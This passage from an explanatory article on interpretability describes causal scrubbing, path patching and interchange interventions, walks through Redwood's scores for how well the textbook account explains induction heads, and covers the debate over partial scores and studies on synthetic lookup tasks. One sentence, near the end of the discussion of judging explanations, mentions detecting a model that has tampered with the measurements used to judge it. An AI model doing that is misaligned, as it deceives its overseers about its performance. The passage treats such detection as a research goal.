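Claims about paths alone also fit into this framework. Chan and colleagues give an early induction hypothesis in which I has the same nodes as G and lacks only the edge from the first layer to the induction heads' values. It implies that this edge is unimportant, without specifying what the other edges carry. Path patching corresponds to a hypothesis whose features are so detailed that no other text matches the reference text on them.

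### Rewriting the graph to sharpen a claim

G must produce the same result as f on every text in D, but it can compute that result in different steps. Experimenters use this freedom to isolate the part of an activation that a claim is about. The simplest rewrite of f gives each later component its own copy of an earlier activation, as path patching does. Another splits an activation into its projection onto a chosen subspace and the remainder, so that experimenters can mark only one of the two as important in the hypothesis.

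#### A previous-token mask

Although the previous-token head attends mostly to the preceding token, its output also contains a little information from other positions. Let u_j = W_O W_V x_j be what the head copies from position j. Its output at position i is then

o_i = A_{i,i−1} u_{i−1} + Σ_{j≠i−1} A_{i,j} u_j

In code, the experimenter gets the first term by multiplying the attention matrix by a mask that is 1 just below the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The opposite mask gives the sum. A footnote in *Causal scrubbing* describes this split by source position, which lets the experimenter mark the first term as important and the sum as unimportant in a hypothesis.

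Suppose the head at "ley" gives weights of 0.80 to "urs", 0.15 to "ley" and 0.05 to "D". Causal scrubbing keeps the contribution 0.80 u_urs and replaces the other two with contributions from another text. If the loss rises, the induction heads were using something that the head had read from "ley" or "D".

#### Separating the attention weight from the content

The masked term still depends on more than the identity of the preceding token. In the first layer, u_urs depends only on "urs", but the weight of 0.80 also depends on the other tokens, because the head computes its query from the current token and the softmax divides attention among all positions. With a different third token, the weight might have been 0.60.

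To test whether that difference matters, the experimenter makes the weight and the content separate nodes, then takes the content from a text with "urs" at position 2 and the weight from any text. This could change 0.80 u_urs to 0.60 u_urs. According to *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, variation in the first layer's attention was not very important in the two-layer model, so an explanation of that model can leave out most of that variation.

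#### Testing an approximation

A third rewrite tests whether a simple formula b can stand in for a complicated activation a. It uses the identity

a = b + (a − b)

and calls the error a − b unimportant. In the scrubbed run, b comes from the current text x and the error from another text x′:

b(x) + [a(x′) − b(x′)]

The researchers used this for three first-layer heads that attend to repeated occurrences of the current token. Their approximation b was the output each head would have if every position attended only to itself.

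Suppose a and b are single numbers, with a = 4.5 and b = 4.0 on the current text, and a = 7.4 and b = 7.0 on the other. The replacement is 4.0 + (7.4 − 7.0) = 4.4, close to the true 4.5. If b were a poor approximation and a were 2.0 on the other text, the replacement would be 4.0 + (2.0 − 7.0) = −1.0.

Replacing a with b would be a different test, because it sets the error to zero. If b were always 10 too low, the replacement would shift the activation by 10, and the model might fail even though b captured everything that varies between texts. Taking the error from another text restores the missing 10. Chan and colleagues consider resampling the error more informative, for the same reasons there are to prefer resampling to zero ablation in general.

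Because rewriting is allowed, a lookup table that lists the model's output for every text in the dataset is also a valid G, though it doesn't resemble the network. Chan and colleagues call the permission to rewrite one of the approach's biggest theoretical problems. A score is informative about the network only if the nodes in the rewritten graph are still recognisable parts of what the network computes, and the algorithm doesn't check whether they are.

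### Why all the swaps happen in one run

Testing each claim in its own run can miss redundancy. Suppose two first-layer heads write the same address and the induction head needs only one copy. Swapping either head's output alone leaves the prediction intact, so the claims "the first head is unimportant" and "the second head is unimportant" both pass. Together they falsely imply that the model needs neither copy. Swapping both outputs in the same run reveals the error, because the prediction then changes.

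Applying every intervention at once also gives a single number for the whole explanation. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers asks whether a simpler method would have worked, and concludes that there is no obvious other way to get such a number.

The researchers' other test case, a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, shows the effect of adding claims:

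- Claim 1: three heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string opens with "(" and has equal numbers of "(" and ")", and the other checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.
- Claim 2: the two counting heads read only from position 1, where an earlier head has written the proportion of open parentheses in a particular form.
- Claim 3: the depth-checking head uses each position only for whether the depth is negative there.

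Testing claims 1 and 2 recovered 88% of the performance, testing claims 1 and 3 recovered 84%, and testing all three recovered 72%. The full hypothesis scored lowest because it permitted more swaps, often several layers deep. It mixed up to 51 texts in a single run, 42 of them in the depth-checking head, which got a different text for each position. These percentages use shuffled labels as the baseline, which is generous, so the full hypothesis's 28-point shortfall suggests that it misses something substantial.

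A low combined score does not show which claim is at fault. Testing smaller combinations, as the researchers did here, helps to find it.

### One text or several for the unimportant inputs

By default, causal scrubbing draws a new text for each node and uses it for all of that node's unimportant inputs. The researchers chose this partly so that, as in path patching, the result would not depend on how finely the experimenter divides the graph. They also wanted the inputs to each node to keep some of the correlations found in real text.

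If the query and key are separate nodes, causal scrubbing gives each its own random text for its unimportant inputs. Path patching would use the same counterfactual text for both, so the two methods can disagree. Suppose the dataset contains English and French texts, and both the query and the key carry +1 for English and −1 for French. The attention score includes the product of these two signals, which is always +1 in an ordinary run.

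A hypothesis that both signals are unimportant passes when they come from the same text, since their product stays at +1. When they come from different texts, the product is −1 whenever one text is English and the other French, so the attention changes and the hypothesis may fail. Whether the hypothesis should pass depends on what the explanation is for. In ordinary use, the language signals never help the model distinguish between texts, but an explanation without them omits something the attention score depends on.

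Experimenters can change the default by rewriting G. Merging two unimportant nodes makes them share a text, while splitting their inputs into separate branches lets them use different texts. These are different hypotheses, so a report of the score should include the sampling rule.

### How the cost grows

An activation may affect the output through several important paths, and each path can require a different input text. The algorithm therefore computes the activation once per path instead of once per run. If an interpretation has three features in each of 12 layers, and each feature depends on all three in the layer below, there are 3¹² = 531,441 paths from the input to the output. The researchers acknowledge in the discussion under the post that, in the worst case, the amount of computation is exponential in the size of the interpretation.

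Unimportant activations take much less computation, because the algorithm takes them from an ordinary run and doesn't trace them back any further. A large model with a small explanation can therefore still be practical to test. The two-layer lookup needs little tracing because each path passes through at most two heads, but splitting every key by position multiplies the number of texts, as the parenthesis example shows.

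Each important swap also requires finding a text with the right feature value. For simple features such as "the token at position 2", an experimenter can group the dataset by feature value once and then draw texts from the matching group.

### Predicting changes as well as invariance

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the behaviour intact if the hypothesis is right. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, the interchange intervention, which also tests predictions about how the output should change. The experimenter runs the network on a base input but fixes one activation at its value on a source input. The experimenter then makes the same swap in the simplified algorithm that is supposed to describe the network, which gives the predicted output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the two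 outputs match.

Geiger and colleagues use the example of a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. For the base input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. In the source input (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), the second pair matches. If an activation in the network represents whether the second pair matches, replacing its base value with its source value should change the answer to yes. They built a network by hand to follow this algorithm, and it gave the predicted answer for every swap.

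For the two-step lookup, suppose the Dursley text also contains "Potter", split into "Pot" and "ter". The experimenter replaces the induction head's query with one from a text whose 42nd token is "Pot". If the account is right, attention will move from "ley" to "ter" and the model will favour "ter". Causal scrubbing never makes this swap, because "Pot" and "urs" are different tokens.

Interchange interventions can reveal when a hypothesis includes a feature that the model does not use. Suppose that, under the hypothesis, the induction head matches both the preceding token and the language of the text, but the head actually uses only the token. Causal scrubbing would draw replacements only from texts in the same language, so it would show no damage. An interchange intervention would take the key from a text in another language. The lookup should then fail if the hypothesis is right, but it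 would still work.

A commenter on *Causal scrubbing* suggested adding swaps that should change the model's behaviour. The reply was that such swaps might take the model so far from its ordinary activations that a correct hypothesis would fail the test. The worry is reasonable, but the swaps that causal scrubbing permits can also combine activations that never occur together.

Interchange interventions require a simplified algorithm whose output can be compared with the network's. This is easy for a yes-or-no task but hard for web text, where an algorithm that only copies would get most tokens wrong. Causal scrubbing uses the features only to choose texts and, as Geiger and colleagues point out, never intervenes on the interpretation.

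A simple interchange intervention gives every component that reads an activation the same new value. Causal scrubbing can give them values from different texts, for example by sending the previous-token head's output on one text to the induction head's key and its output on another text to a different head. Geiger and colleagues express both path patching and causal scrubbing in their own framework by letting one interchange intervention use the results of another. Their version of causal scrubbing draws a separate text for each unimportant connection, so it can give a different score from the original algorithm.

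### Exact agreement and the supply of texts

The algorithm swaps an activation only if the feature it represents has exactly the same value in both texts. If a head's output represents the proportion of open parentheses, an activation from a text with a proportion of 0.50 can't replace one from a text with 0.51, however similar the activations are. The researchers consider this inconsistent, because they require exact agreement for each swap but accept explanations that preserve performance only approximately.

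The same restriction affects what Chan and colleagues call soft induction. After seeing A followed by B, a model may expect something like B after something like A. If the hypothesis defines a feature as the exact preceding token, it allows no swaps between similar tokens. The experimenter can group similar tokens, but then the hypothesis treats all tokens in a group as identical.

The researchers have experimented with a generalised version in which the hypothesis assigns probabilities to swaps, which allows close matches. They had not settled some basic questions about it, including how to combine two hypotheses.

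The dataset sets another limit. If "urs" makes up one in 10,000 tokens, about 10 texts in 100,000 will have it at position 2. Requiring particular tokens at several positions can leave no choice of text. *Causal scrubbing* gives an example in which a first name and a surname must each appear at three specified positions. Web text probably contains only one such sequence.

In the published pseudocode, the current text always counts as agreeing with itself. When no other text qualifies, the algorithm draws the same text again and replaces the activation with an identical one. The loss then stays low, as it would if the claim had passed, even though the claim was not tested. Experimenters can detect this by counting how many different texts are available for each swap.

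One solution is to generate suitable texts. For first-layer activations, an experimenter can keep the tokens that the feature depends on and fill the other positions from another text, much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues spliced a reference text's last token onto a counterfactual. This provides as many replacements as needed, but the spliced texts are rarely natural language, so the model may behave in ways it never does on the original dataset.

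## Causal scrubbing of induction heads: from 35% to 89% of the loss recovered

In 2022 Redwood Research, the AI safety group that developed causal scrubbing, used it to measure how much of the induction heads' behavior the textbook account explains in the two-layer model. The account recovered 35% of the loss. The researchers then revised it several times, and their last three versions recovered between 86% and 91%.

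All the experiments use the filtered web text. Ablating the induction heads raises the average loss by 0.053, and every score is the share of that increase that a hypothesis recovers. The researchers specified only which information reaches the induction heads, from which positions and through which first-layer heads, without using human-readable features such as "the token at position 2". A high score therefore supports a claim about what the heads read, but doesn't test whether they match and copy as the textbook account describes.

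### The textbook account, one input at a time

To test the value claim, the researchers took the token embeddings from the original text and all of the first layer's output from the paired text. This recovered 90% of the loss, and the same experiment on the query recovered 51%.

To test the claim about the induction heads' keys, the researchers allowed only head 0.0, the previous-token head, as a source. They kept only the part of its output that the previous-token mask selects, and took its attention weights from the paired text. This intervention recovered 79% of the loss. When the researchers intervened on the keys, queries and values in the same run, the loss recovered fell to 35%.

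The claim about the query is the weakest part of the account, although it looks like the safest of the three. The induction head reads the current token from the residual stream, but it also reads the transformed copies of that token that first-layer heads add. In the scrubbed run, the embedding at position 42 still encodes "urs", while the copies encode the token at position 42 of the paired text. If that token is "the", the query partly matches "the". Some of the missing 49% may come from this wrong information rather than from the loss of the right information.

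The researchers described the experiment to some of Olsson's coauthors on the induction heads paper and asked them to guess the result. Their guesses were roughly right, so at least some of them didn't expect the textbook account they helped develop to be complete.

### Separate tests and the joint test

Each separate test changes one of the induction heads' inputs and leaves the other two as they are in the normal model. When the researchers scrub the value, for example, the query and key still contain everything the textbook account leaves out, so the heads attend to the right place. The separate scores average 73%, so a reader who saw only those scores might conclude that the account was mostly right.

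In the joint test, the errors accumulate. The separate shortfalls are 10, 49 and 21 points, which add up to 80, while the joint shortfall is 65. Multiplying the scores comes closer:

0.90 × 0.51 × 0.79 ≈ 0.36

The product fits if a bad query removes half of the benefit and a bad value then removes only a tenth of what remains. The researchers don't propose this rule, and it doesn't fit the path patching scores, where the product is 17% and the joint result is 28.2%.

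The product is still a useful check for redundancy. If two inputs carried copies of the same information, the joint score would be well below the product, but it isn't for the textbook account or any later version. This explanation looks good in separate tests mainly because each test leaves most of the normal computation in place.

### Letting in the usual attention of first-layer heads

The first revision allows for the transformed copies. The researchers guessed that the induction heads had adapted to how much first-layer heads attend to their own position on average. Heads other than 0.0 might also attend a fair amount to the preceding token, and the textbook account leaves them out.

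They therefore let all eight first-layer heads contribute, but took every attention weight from the paired text. Suppose a head at "ley" normally gives 0.35 of its attention to "ley" itself, but gives 0.28 to its own position at the same place in the paired text. The scrubbed value then contains 0.28 times what the head copies from "ley", and the rest of the head's output comes from the paired text. The induction heads receive the right token at a typical strength, but nothing that depends on how the first layer responded to this particular text.

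The value score rose from 90% to 97%, the query from 51% to 76% and the key from 79% to 86%. For all three together, the share of the loss recovered rose from 35% to 62%. This is the largest gain in the study, and as with path patching, much of it comes from letting the same tokens arrive by more routes.

### A window of three tokens

The value was now nearly complete, but the query and key weren't. The researchers had two ideas about what was missing. The induction heads might respond more strongly when two tokens match instead of one, as "D" and "urs" do in the Dursley example. Or the key might restrict induction to certain kinds of attended tokens, regardless of what came before them.

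They allowed both the query and the key to use information from the current position and the two before it. In the Dursley example, the key at position 3 can use "D", "urs" and "ley", and the query at position 42 can use "D", "urs" and the token before them. Only "D" and "urs" appear in both, so a three-position window allows a two-token match. The key's remaining token, "ley", is the one the head would copy.

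The query score rose to 87%, the key score to 91% and the joint score to 76%. Of the sets of positions the researchers tried, this was the smallest that captured nearly all of the effect. The experiment doesn't distinguish between their two ideas, because the window permits both. It also permits the parroting that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later proposed for head 1.5, since parroting requires information about the attended token in the key. Their three-token window is different, because it covers the three tokens before the attended position and leaves out the attended token itself.

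### Heads that attend to every copy of a token

Heads 0.2 and 0.5 often put almost all their attention on the current token and its earlier occurrences. Head 0.1 does this to a lesser extent. For instance, at the last "Democratic" in a political article, head 0.2 also attends to all the earlier copies of the word.

Spreading attention over several copies of a token hardly affects the head's output. A first-layer head copies only token embeddings, and this model doesn't add positions to the values, so a third of the attention on each of three copies gives the same result as all of it on one. But the spreading matters a great deal when the attention weights come from another text, because the repeated words are in different positions there and most of the weights fall on unrelated tokens. If the average weight left on matching tokens were 0.3, an example the researchers give, the signal in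 the scrubbed run would have less than a third of its normal strength.

Head 0.0 has a similar problem because it doesn't always attend to the preceding token. So the researchers ran heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on the original text, without masks or borrowed attention, when computing the queries and keys. The query score rose to 98% and the key score to 97%. The value score stayed at 97%, and the joint score reached 91%.

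### Score against specificity

That is the highest joint score in the study, but the researchers weren't satisfied with the hypothesis behind it. The hypothesis now allows half of the first-layer heads to send anything they read, from any position, to the induction heads' queries and keys. It no longer includes the claim that head 0.0 supplies the preceding token, so the score would be the same if the head supplied something quite different.

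The next version restored some restrictions. For the query, the researchers applied the rewrite a = b + (a − b) to heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, so that only the self-attention approximation b came from the original text. For the keys and values, they went back to the version with the three-token window, so head 0.0 was no longer exempt.

The query recovered 97%, only one point less than when the heads ran freely. The hypothesis is now more specific, because it holds that the current token is all that matters in three heads' contribution to the query. The key score fell from 97% to 91%, and the joint score from 91% to 86%. Almost all of the joint drop comes from the key.

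The score alone is a poor guide because it can rise for different reasons. Removing restrictions raised it from 76% to 91%, while the rise from 76% to 86% came from a more accurate description, since the approximation lets these three heads bring less of the original text into the query than the three-token window did. They now contribute one token at full strength, whereas before they could contribute three at whatever strength the paired text gave.

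*Causal scrubbing* gives 86% as the result in its summary of the study and leaves out the 91% version. There is no agreed way to weigh percentage points against specificity, but this seems the right choice for readers who want to know what the heads read, since the 91% version gains its extra five points by leaving that unspecified.

### When the previous-token head attends elsewhere

A final revision concerned the key, where taking head 0.0's attention weights from the paired text still reduced the loss recovered. If the head attends somewhere unusual in that text at an important position, the key at that position loses the information that marks it.

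The researchers looked for cases where the head behaves unusually. In "I've", the tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe into two tokens, and at "ve" the head skips over them and attends to "I". On full stops it often attends more to the current position. They turned these observations into a rule that calls a position atypical in any of these cases:

- The previous token is part of a curly quotation mark or apostrophe.
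- The previous token is "a" or "an".
- The current token is "." or "to".

All other positions are typical. In the scrubbed run, head 0.0's attention weights at a position could come only from a text whose token at that position was in the same class.

This raised the key score from 91% to 94% and the joint score from 86% to 89%. The researchers give the key's improvement as 94% to 97% in their summary sentence, but as 91% to 94% in their list of results. The products of the separate scores agree with the list. The product is 88% with a key score of 94%, close to the reported joint score of 89%, but would be 91% with a key score of 97%.

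| Version | Query | Key | Value | Product | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 36% | 35% |
| Usual first-layer attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 63% | 62% |
| Three-token window | 87% | 91% | 97% | 77% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads left alone | 98% | 97% | 97% | 92% | 91% |
| Self-attention approximation in the query | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| Typical and atypical positions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 88% | 89% |

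The researchers say that the rule is partly wrong. It allows swaps between "a" and a full stop, although the head tends to attend two positions back after "a" and does not do this on a full stop. Still, an arbitrary division of tokens into two classes should hardly help, because a text from the same class would be as likely as any other to have the wrong attention. The gain therefore suggests that the rule captures something real about the head.

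The gain from 86% to 89% is also small, about 0.0016 in loss, and the study gives no error estimates. The paired text won't always have a token of the right class in the right place, so this experiment must also draw on other texts, which makes it less closely matched to the rest. The researchers also don't report testing the final hypothesis on texts they hadn't used while refining it. They present the study mainly as a demonstration of the method, and these doubts matter little for a gain as large as 35% to 89%, but they make the gain from 86% to 89% less secure.

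Over the whole series of changes, the loss recovered for the query rose by 46 points. About 35 of these came from letting the current token arrive through first-layer heads, first with their usual attention and later with the approximation. The other 11 came with the wider window. This split depends on the order of the changes, but most of what the textbook account left out about the query seems to be the same information arriving through other paths.

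### Comparison with the path patching study

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the textbook account on what appears to be the same model as in the causal scrubbing study. The architecture and training data match, heads 0.0, 1.5 and 1.6 serve the same functions, and Goldowsky-Dill worked on both studies. Some doubt remains because their baseline on the filtered text is too large to be consistent with the average losses in the causal scrubbing study.

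| | Causal scrubbing | Path patching |
|---|---|---|
| Text scored | Tokens after which induction tends to help | All tokens |
| Measure | Change in average loss | Average absolute change per token |
| What head 0.0 may send to the key | The preceding token, with attention weights from another text | Any token up to the attended one |
| Query | 51% | 48.7% |
| Key | 79% | 53.3% |
| Value | 90% | 64.1% |
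| All three | 35% | 28.2% |

The joint scores look similar, but that is partly luck, since the value and key scores differ by about 26 points each.

Both studies claimed that only the embedding matters for the value, so the treatment of head 0.0 can't explain the gap in the value scores. Unless the models differ, the gap must come from the text or the measure. For the key, path patching tested a weaker claim, which should have scored higher under equal conditions. It scored much lower, so the other differences must outweigh the effect of strictness. How much strictness alone lowers the score is unknown, because neither study reports a strict and a loose version of the claim with everything else held fixed. The version that scored 91% freed head 0.0, but it also freed three other heads.

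The effect of the text is easier to isolate. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their three-token hypothesis, it scored 32 points higher on the filtered subset than on all tokens. They didn't make this comparison for the textbook account. The causal scrubbing researchers also report that their scores fall when they include all tokens, but they don't say by how much.

Published averages aren't enough to determine the effect of the measure, or even its direction. For example, suppose that ablating the induction heads changes the losses on two tokens by +1.0 and −0.2.

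| Changes under the hypothesis | Loss recovered | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 and −0.3 | 75% | 33% |
| +0.4 and 0 | 50% | 67% |

In the upper row, errors in opposite directions cancel in the average loss but not in the average absolute change. In the lower row, the hypothesis removes the change on the token where ablation lowered the loss, which improves its score only under the absolute measure. Separating the effect of the text from that of the measure would require the loss on each token from both studies.

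In both studies, though, the value claim does best, the query claim does worst, and the textbook account leaves most of the heads' effect unexplained.

### What a partial score means

Researchers and readers of these experiments have disagreed about whether 35% is a bad result. A few months after *Causal scrubbing* appeared, Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, wrote in its comments that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored near 95%. With lower scores, he couldn't tell whether an explanation was mostly right with minor omissions or too incomplete to be useful. He had first thought such explanations were seriously incomplete, but had become much less sure.

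He was more negative in a January 2024 review of the work. He wrote that the results showed that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people claimed, and that causal scrubbing's main contribution was negative results about interpretability. Those results led Redwood to give up this line of research. In his view, explanations look bad under causal scrubbing because they are unimpressive. He also acknowledged that the team hadn't persuaded many people that a low score means an explanation is wrong in an important way.

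Neel Nanda, who co-authored the papers that introduced induction heads, was enthusiastic about the method but worried that it set the bar too high for what counts as a circuit. Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) discussed the question in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue that included Shlegeris. One of Nanda's opponents denied that induction heads exist, if the term means heads that are well explained by the hypothesis that they do induction. Nanda replied that he had never claimed they do only induction. In his view, they show that models have some structure people can understand, which wasn't guaranteed in advance.

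The participants also discussed replacing an induction head with a short program that does strict induction. Based on the causal scrubbing results, the Redwood side guessed that this would recover 10% to 20% of the loss, relative to replacing the head's output with its mean. The guess is lower than 35% because the program would have to reproduce what the head computes, while the scrubbing test only restricts what the real head reads.

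Nanda suggested that part of any shortfall might come from clumsy ablations rather than a missing algorithm. Resampling can bring in odd information, and a head may normally cancel part of what another head writes. His opponent saw no reason to assume this when the explanation might be wrong. In the induction study, the 86% version still mixes two texts in the queries, keys and values, yet it loses only 14 points, so mixing texts probably doesn't explain most of the 65 points that the textbook account loses. It could explain some of them, because the textbook test replaces more of the first layer's output.

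### How high a score would be enough

Greenblatt proposed a threshold of about 99% for large models. By his rough calculation, an explanation that recovered less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement over simple word-pair statistics would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. The missing part could include everything that makes GPT-4 worth worrying about. Nanda found this compelling, but answered that the safety-relevant difference between the two models probably lies in a few crucial places rather than in a small improvement everywhere.

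In the comments on the dialogue, the researcher John Wentworth called 99% a reasonable everyday standard. Rohin Shah replied that interpretability work with sparse explanations doesn't reach it, even for pieces of a model's behaviour. The induction study fits Shah's description, since its hypothesis recovered only 91% of the loss even with half of the first-layer heads unrestricted.

However, these percentages use different baselines, so they aren't directly comparable. Greenblatt's baseline is a very weak language model, while the induction study's is the model being studied with two heads removed. Against a baseline as weak as Greenblatt's, even the textbook account could score well above 90%, so a threshold means little unless the baseline is fixed.

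A more specific explanation also scored lower in the example Nanda offered as the best explanation of a single component on ordinary text. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* he described a head in GPT-2 that lowers the probability of tokens the model would otherwise copy. Restricting the head to that function kept 77% of its effect, but adding a more detailed account of how it chooses where to attend reduced this to 30–40%. One of the Redwood participants objected that 30–40% isn't a complete explanation.

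The LessWrong post *some common confusion about induction heads* suggests that the textbook circuit probably recovers more of the loss than any other choice of a single path for each of the three inputs. The post leaves open whether the textbook account is mostly true but missing details, or describes only a small part of what the heads do. *interpretability science*, a blog post on testing such claims, raises the related problem that a single number is hard to interpret without a reference to compare it with.

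In the two-layer model, an experimenter could supply that reference by scoring every explanation of the same size as the textbook account. Each of the induction heads' three inputs can come from the embedding or from one of eight first-layer heads, so if both induction heads use the same sources, there are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 such explanations. If the textbook account scored 35% and the next best 10%, that would be strong evidence that it describes the main route, but if dozens of others scored 30%, it would be little better than an arbitrary choice.

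Explanations can score well under causal scrubbing. Lawrence Chan, another of the researchers, replied to Shlegeris's review that he had tested existing explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. He found that they held up quite well, though he gave no figures. He also pointed to other small models whose explanations had been confirmed with similar tests. This weakens the complaint that the test is too strict for any explanation to pass. But the components of a network trained on one arithmetic task are much less likely to have several jobs than those of a model trained on web text, so Chan's result doesn't show that a better account of induction heads would score as well.

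### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Shlegeris proposed that researchers use the score to search for explanations, but judge those explanations by whether they help with a separate task. Examples include constructing inputs that make the model fail and telling apart cases where a model reaches similar answers by different mechanisms. He compared this to training language models, where developers optimise for predicting web text but care whether the finished model is useful.

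A small test of this kind for the induction heads could use a text that contains both "Dursley" and "bursary" and now reads "Durs". An account in which the heads also match the "D" predicts "ley", while the one-token account, which matches only "urs", doesn't favor "ley" over "ary". Someone with the better account should be able to write texts on which the model copies the wrong token, and to predict which token it will copy.

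By his 2024 review, Shlegeris no longer expected faithful explanations of any but toy models, so measuring faithfulness seemed unimportant to him. He recommended that any technique using a model's internals be tested directly on practical problems, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to judge it. Nanda has since moved some way in the same direction. Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview recorded in July 2025, says Nanda has given up hope of fully reverse-engineering models and now treats interpretability as one useful tool among many.

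Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also hoped that quite incomplete explanations could be useful, for example in finding inputs that make a model fail. They suggested measuring how well their score predicts success at that task, but didn't do so.

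## The same question in transformers trained on synthetic lookup tasks

In the model trained on web text, the textbook account recovered only 35% of the loss, possibly because the induction heads also learn other functions from web text, such as parroting. Experimenters can avoid most of these other functions by writing their own training data so that a model does well only if it uses the context.

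### Two kinds of lookup task

In the usual task, the model reads a sequence of items and labels, such as "A 0 B 1 A", and has to output 0, the label that followed the first A. Labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising that A goes with 0 doesn't help. Under the two-step account, a previous-token head records at the 0 that A came before it, and an induction head at the final A matches that record and copies the 0.

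Another task uses random sequences from Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before it. Every chain has its own transition probabilities, and the model has to estimate them from the sequence. Suppose there are ten possible states and all sets of transition probabilities are equally likely in advance. The best estimate of the probability that state t follows the current state s is then

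P(t follows s) = (m + 1) / (n + 10)

Here n is the number of earlier occurrences of s that have a successor, and m is the number of those followed by t. If s has occurred 20 times and t followed it 8 times, the estimate is 9/30, or 0.30. An induction head can supply these frequencies by spreading its attention over all the successors of s and averaging what it copies.

### One head in each layer

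Muşat and colleagues used the item-label task and a model with two attention layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. With only 32 tokens and 32 positions, they could use the weights to calculate the score each head gives to every combination. In the second layer, the large scores occur where the current token matches the token the first head fetched for the attended position. The output weights then favour the token that the second head reads directly at that position. All three claims of the textbook account hold in this model, apart from some noise in the weights.

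Weights are better evidence here than in the web-text model because information can pass through only one first-layer head. But the researchers didn't replace any activations, so they have no score for how much of the performance the three routes explain.

They also built a simplified model to study how training arrives at this result. It stores each head's output beside its input instead of adding the two. Let x_i be the token vector at position i and r_i the vector that the first head fetches for that position. The second head's score for position j is then

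s_ij = b₁ x_i·x_j + b₂ x_i·r_j + b₃ r_i·x_j + b₄ r_i·r_j + eight terms that involve positions

The textbook account needs only b₂, which compares the current token with what the first head wrote at the attended position. If the query also used the first head's output, b₃ or b₄ would have to be large.

Muşat and colleagues prove that 19 such numbers describe the whole network throughout training: 3 in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that the data have no preferred direction. For instance, rotating all the item vectors leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so it must also leave the average gradient unchanged. Only very simple matrices stay unchanged in this way, and one or two numbers are enough to describe each.

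By the end of training, only three of the 19 numbers were large. They control the first head's attention to the preceding item, the match b₂, and the copying of what the second head reads directly. Three of the numbers would also be enough for the alternative mechanism from GPT-2, in which the induction head's query uses the position of the first copy, but training did not produce it.

When the researchers held the other sixteen numbers at zero throughout training, the loss fell in much the same way but slightly sooner, so the three textbook routes are enough for this model to learn the task.

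Of the three numbers, the one for copying grows first, because an untrained head averages over the whole context, and that average already includes the right label. Matching comes next, because the untrained first head leaves a faint trace of each item at the label that follows it, and the second head can learn to use that trace. Attention to the preceding item sharpens last. For a context with N pairs, copying takes time proportional to N to appear, and the other two take time proportional to N².

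### Eight heads in each layer

The earlier study *What needs to go right for an induction head?* has less clear-cut results because its model has eight heads per layer. The items are images of handwritten characters, converted to vectors, and each sequence contains two item-label pairs followed by a query. Guessing at random is right 20% of the time among the five possible labels and 50% of the time between the two labels in the sequence. The trained model scored 99.99% and also did well on characters and pairs of labels it had not seen in training.

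Several second-layer heads did the same job. Zeroing any one of them had almost no effect, except for head 3, and even without head 3 accuracy stayed near 98%. When every other second-layer head was zeroed, head 3 alone reached 98% accuracy and head 2 alone reached 75%. Someone who had only zeroed heads one at a time might have concluded that most of them did nothing.

The previous-token heads are redundant as well. The attention patterns pointed to heads 1, 2 and 5 in the first layer, but zeroing them one at a time made only head 2 look important. To find out which heads work together, the researchers left one head active in each layer and kept the second layer's values as they were in the normal run. They looked for pairs that scored above 50%:

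| Previous-token head | Induction heads it can support alone |
|---|---|
| Head 1 | Head 3 |
| Head 2 | Heads 1, 2 and 3 |
| Head 5 | Heads 1 and 3 |

The wiring is therefore many-to-many. The best pair, head 2 feeding head 3, reached 90%, so an explanation naming only those two heads would look good but omit five other working links. The 90% also depends on values from an intact first layer, so it supports only the claim about where the induction head attends.

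### Testing the values separately from the attention

To separate the first layer's two roles, the researchers applied pattern-preserving ablation to groups of its heads. They then repeated the ablation while preserving the second layer's values instead of the attention patterns, so that any damage had to come through the queries or keys.

| First-layer heads set to zero | Accuracy with patterns preserved | Accuracy with values preserved |
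|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads (1, 2 and 5) | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight heads | 55% | 11% |

The textbook account explains attention well. When only the three previous-token heads fed the second layer's queries and keys, accuracy was 99.32%. This experiment doesn't test the claims about keys and queries separately, because the previous-token heads could still affect both.

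The value claim, that the induction heads copy only the label's embedding, fails. If it were true, zeroing the whole first layer while preserving the attention patterns would not reduce accuracy, but accuracy fell to 55%. The five heads that don't attend to the previous token contribute to the values, and head 6 contributes most. By contrast, the value claim scored best in both web-text studies.

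Zeroing all eight heads damaged the values less than zeroing only those five (55% against 34.27%). The previous-token heads' output evidently also reaches the values, where it does harm once the other heads are zeroed. The researchers saw a similar effect with only one second-layer head active, when zeroing the previous-token heads sometimes improved accuracy. They attribute this to interference.

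The experiment replaced the first layer's output with zeros, so it shows that the values depend on this output, but not that the output identifies the label. Replacing it with the output from a sequence with a different label would test whether it does. The 11% in the last row suggests that the zeros do more than remove information, because random guessing would score 20%.

### Clamping part of the computation during training

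The same study introduced clamping, which means fixing an activation at a chosen value throughout training. Unlike ordinary ablation, which shows what a trained network depends on, clamping shows how the rest of the network learns when one part of the computation is already perfect.

Without clamping, accuracy stays at about 50% for a long time because the model guesses between the two labels in the sequence. The loss then drops over about 200,000 iterations. To find out which parts of the circuit cause this delay, the researchers kept one second-layer head, head 3, and clamped different steps:

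| Clamped part | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| One first-layer head's attention, fixed on the previous token | Much the same plateau and drop |
| The whole first layer | Drop took about 75,000 iterations |
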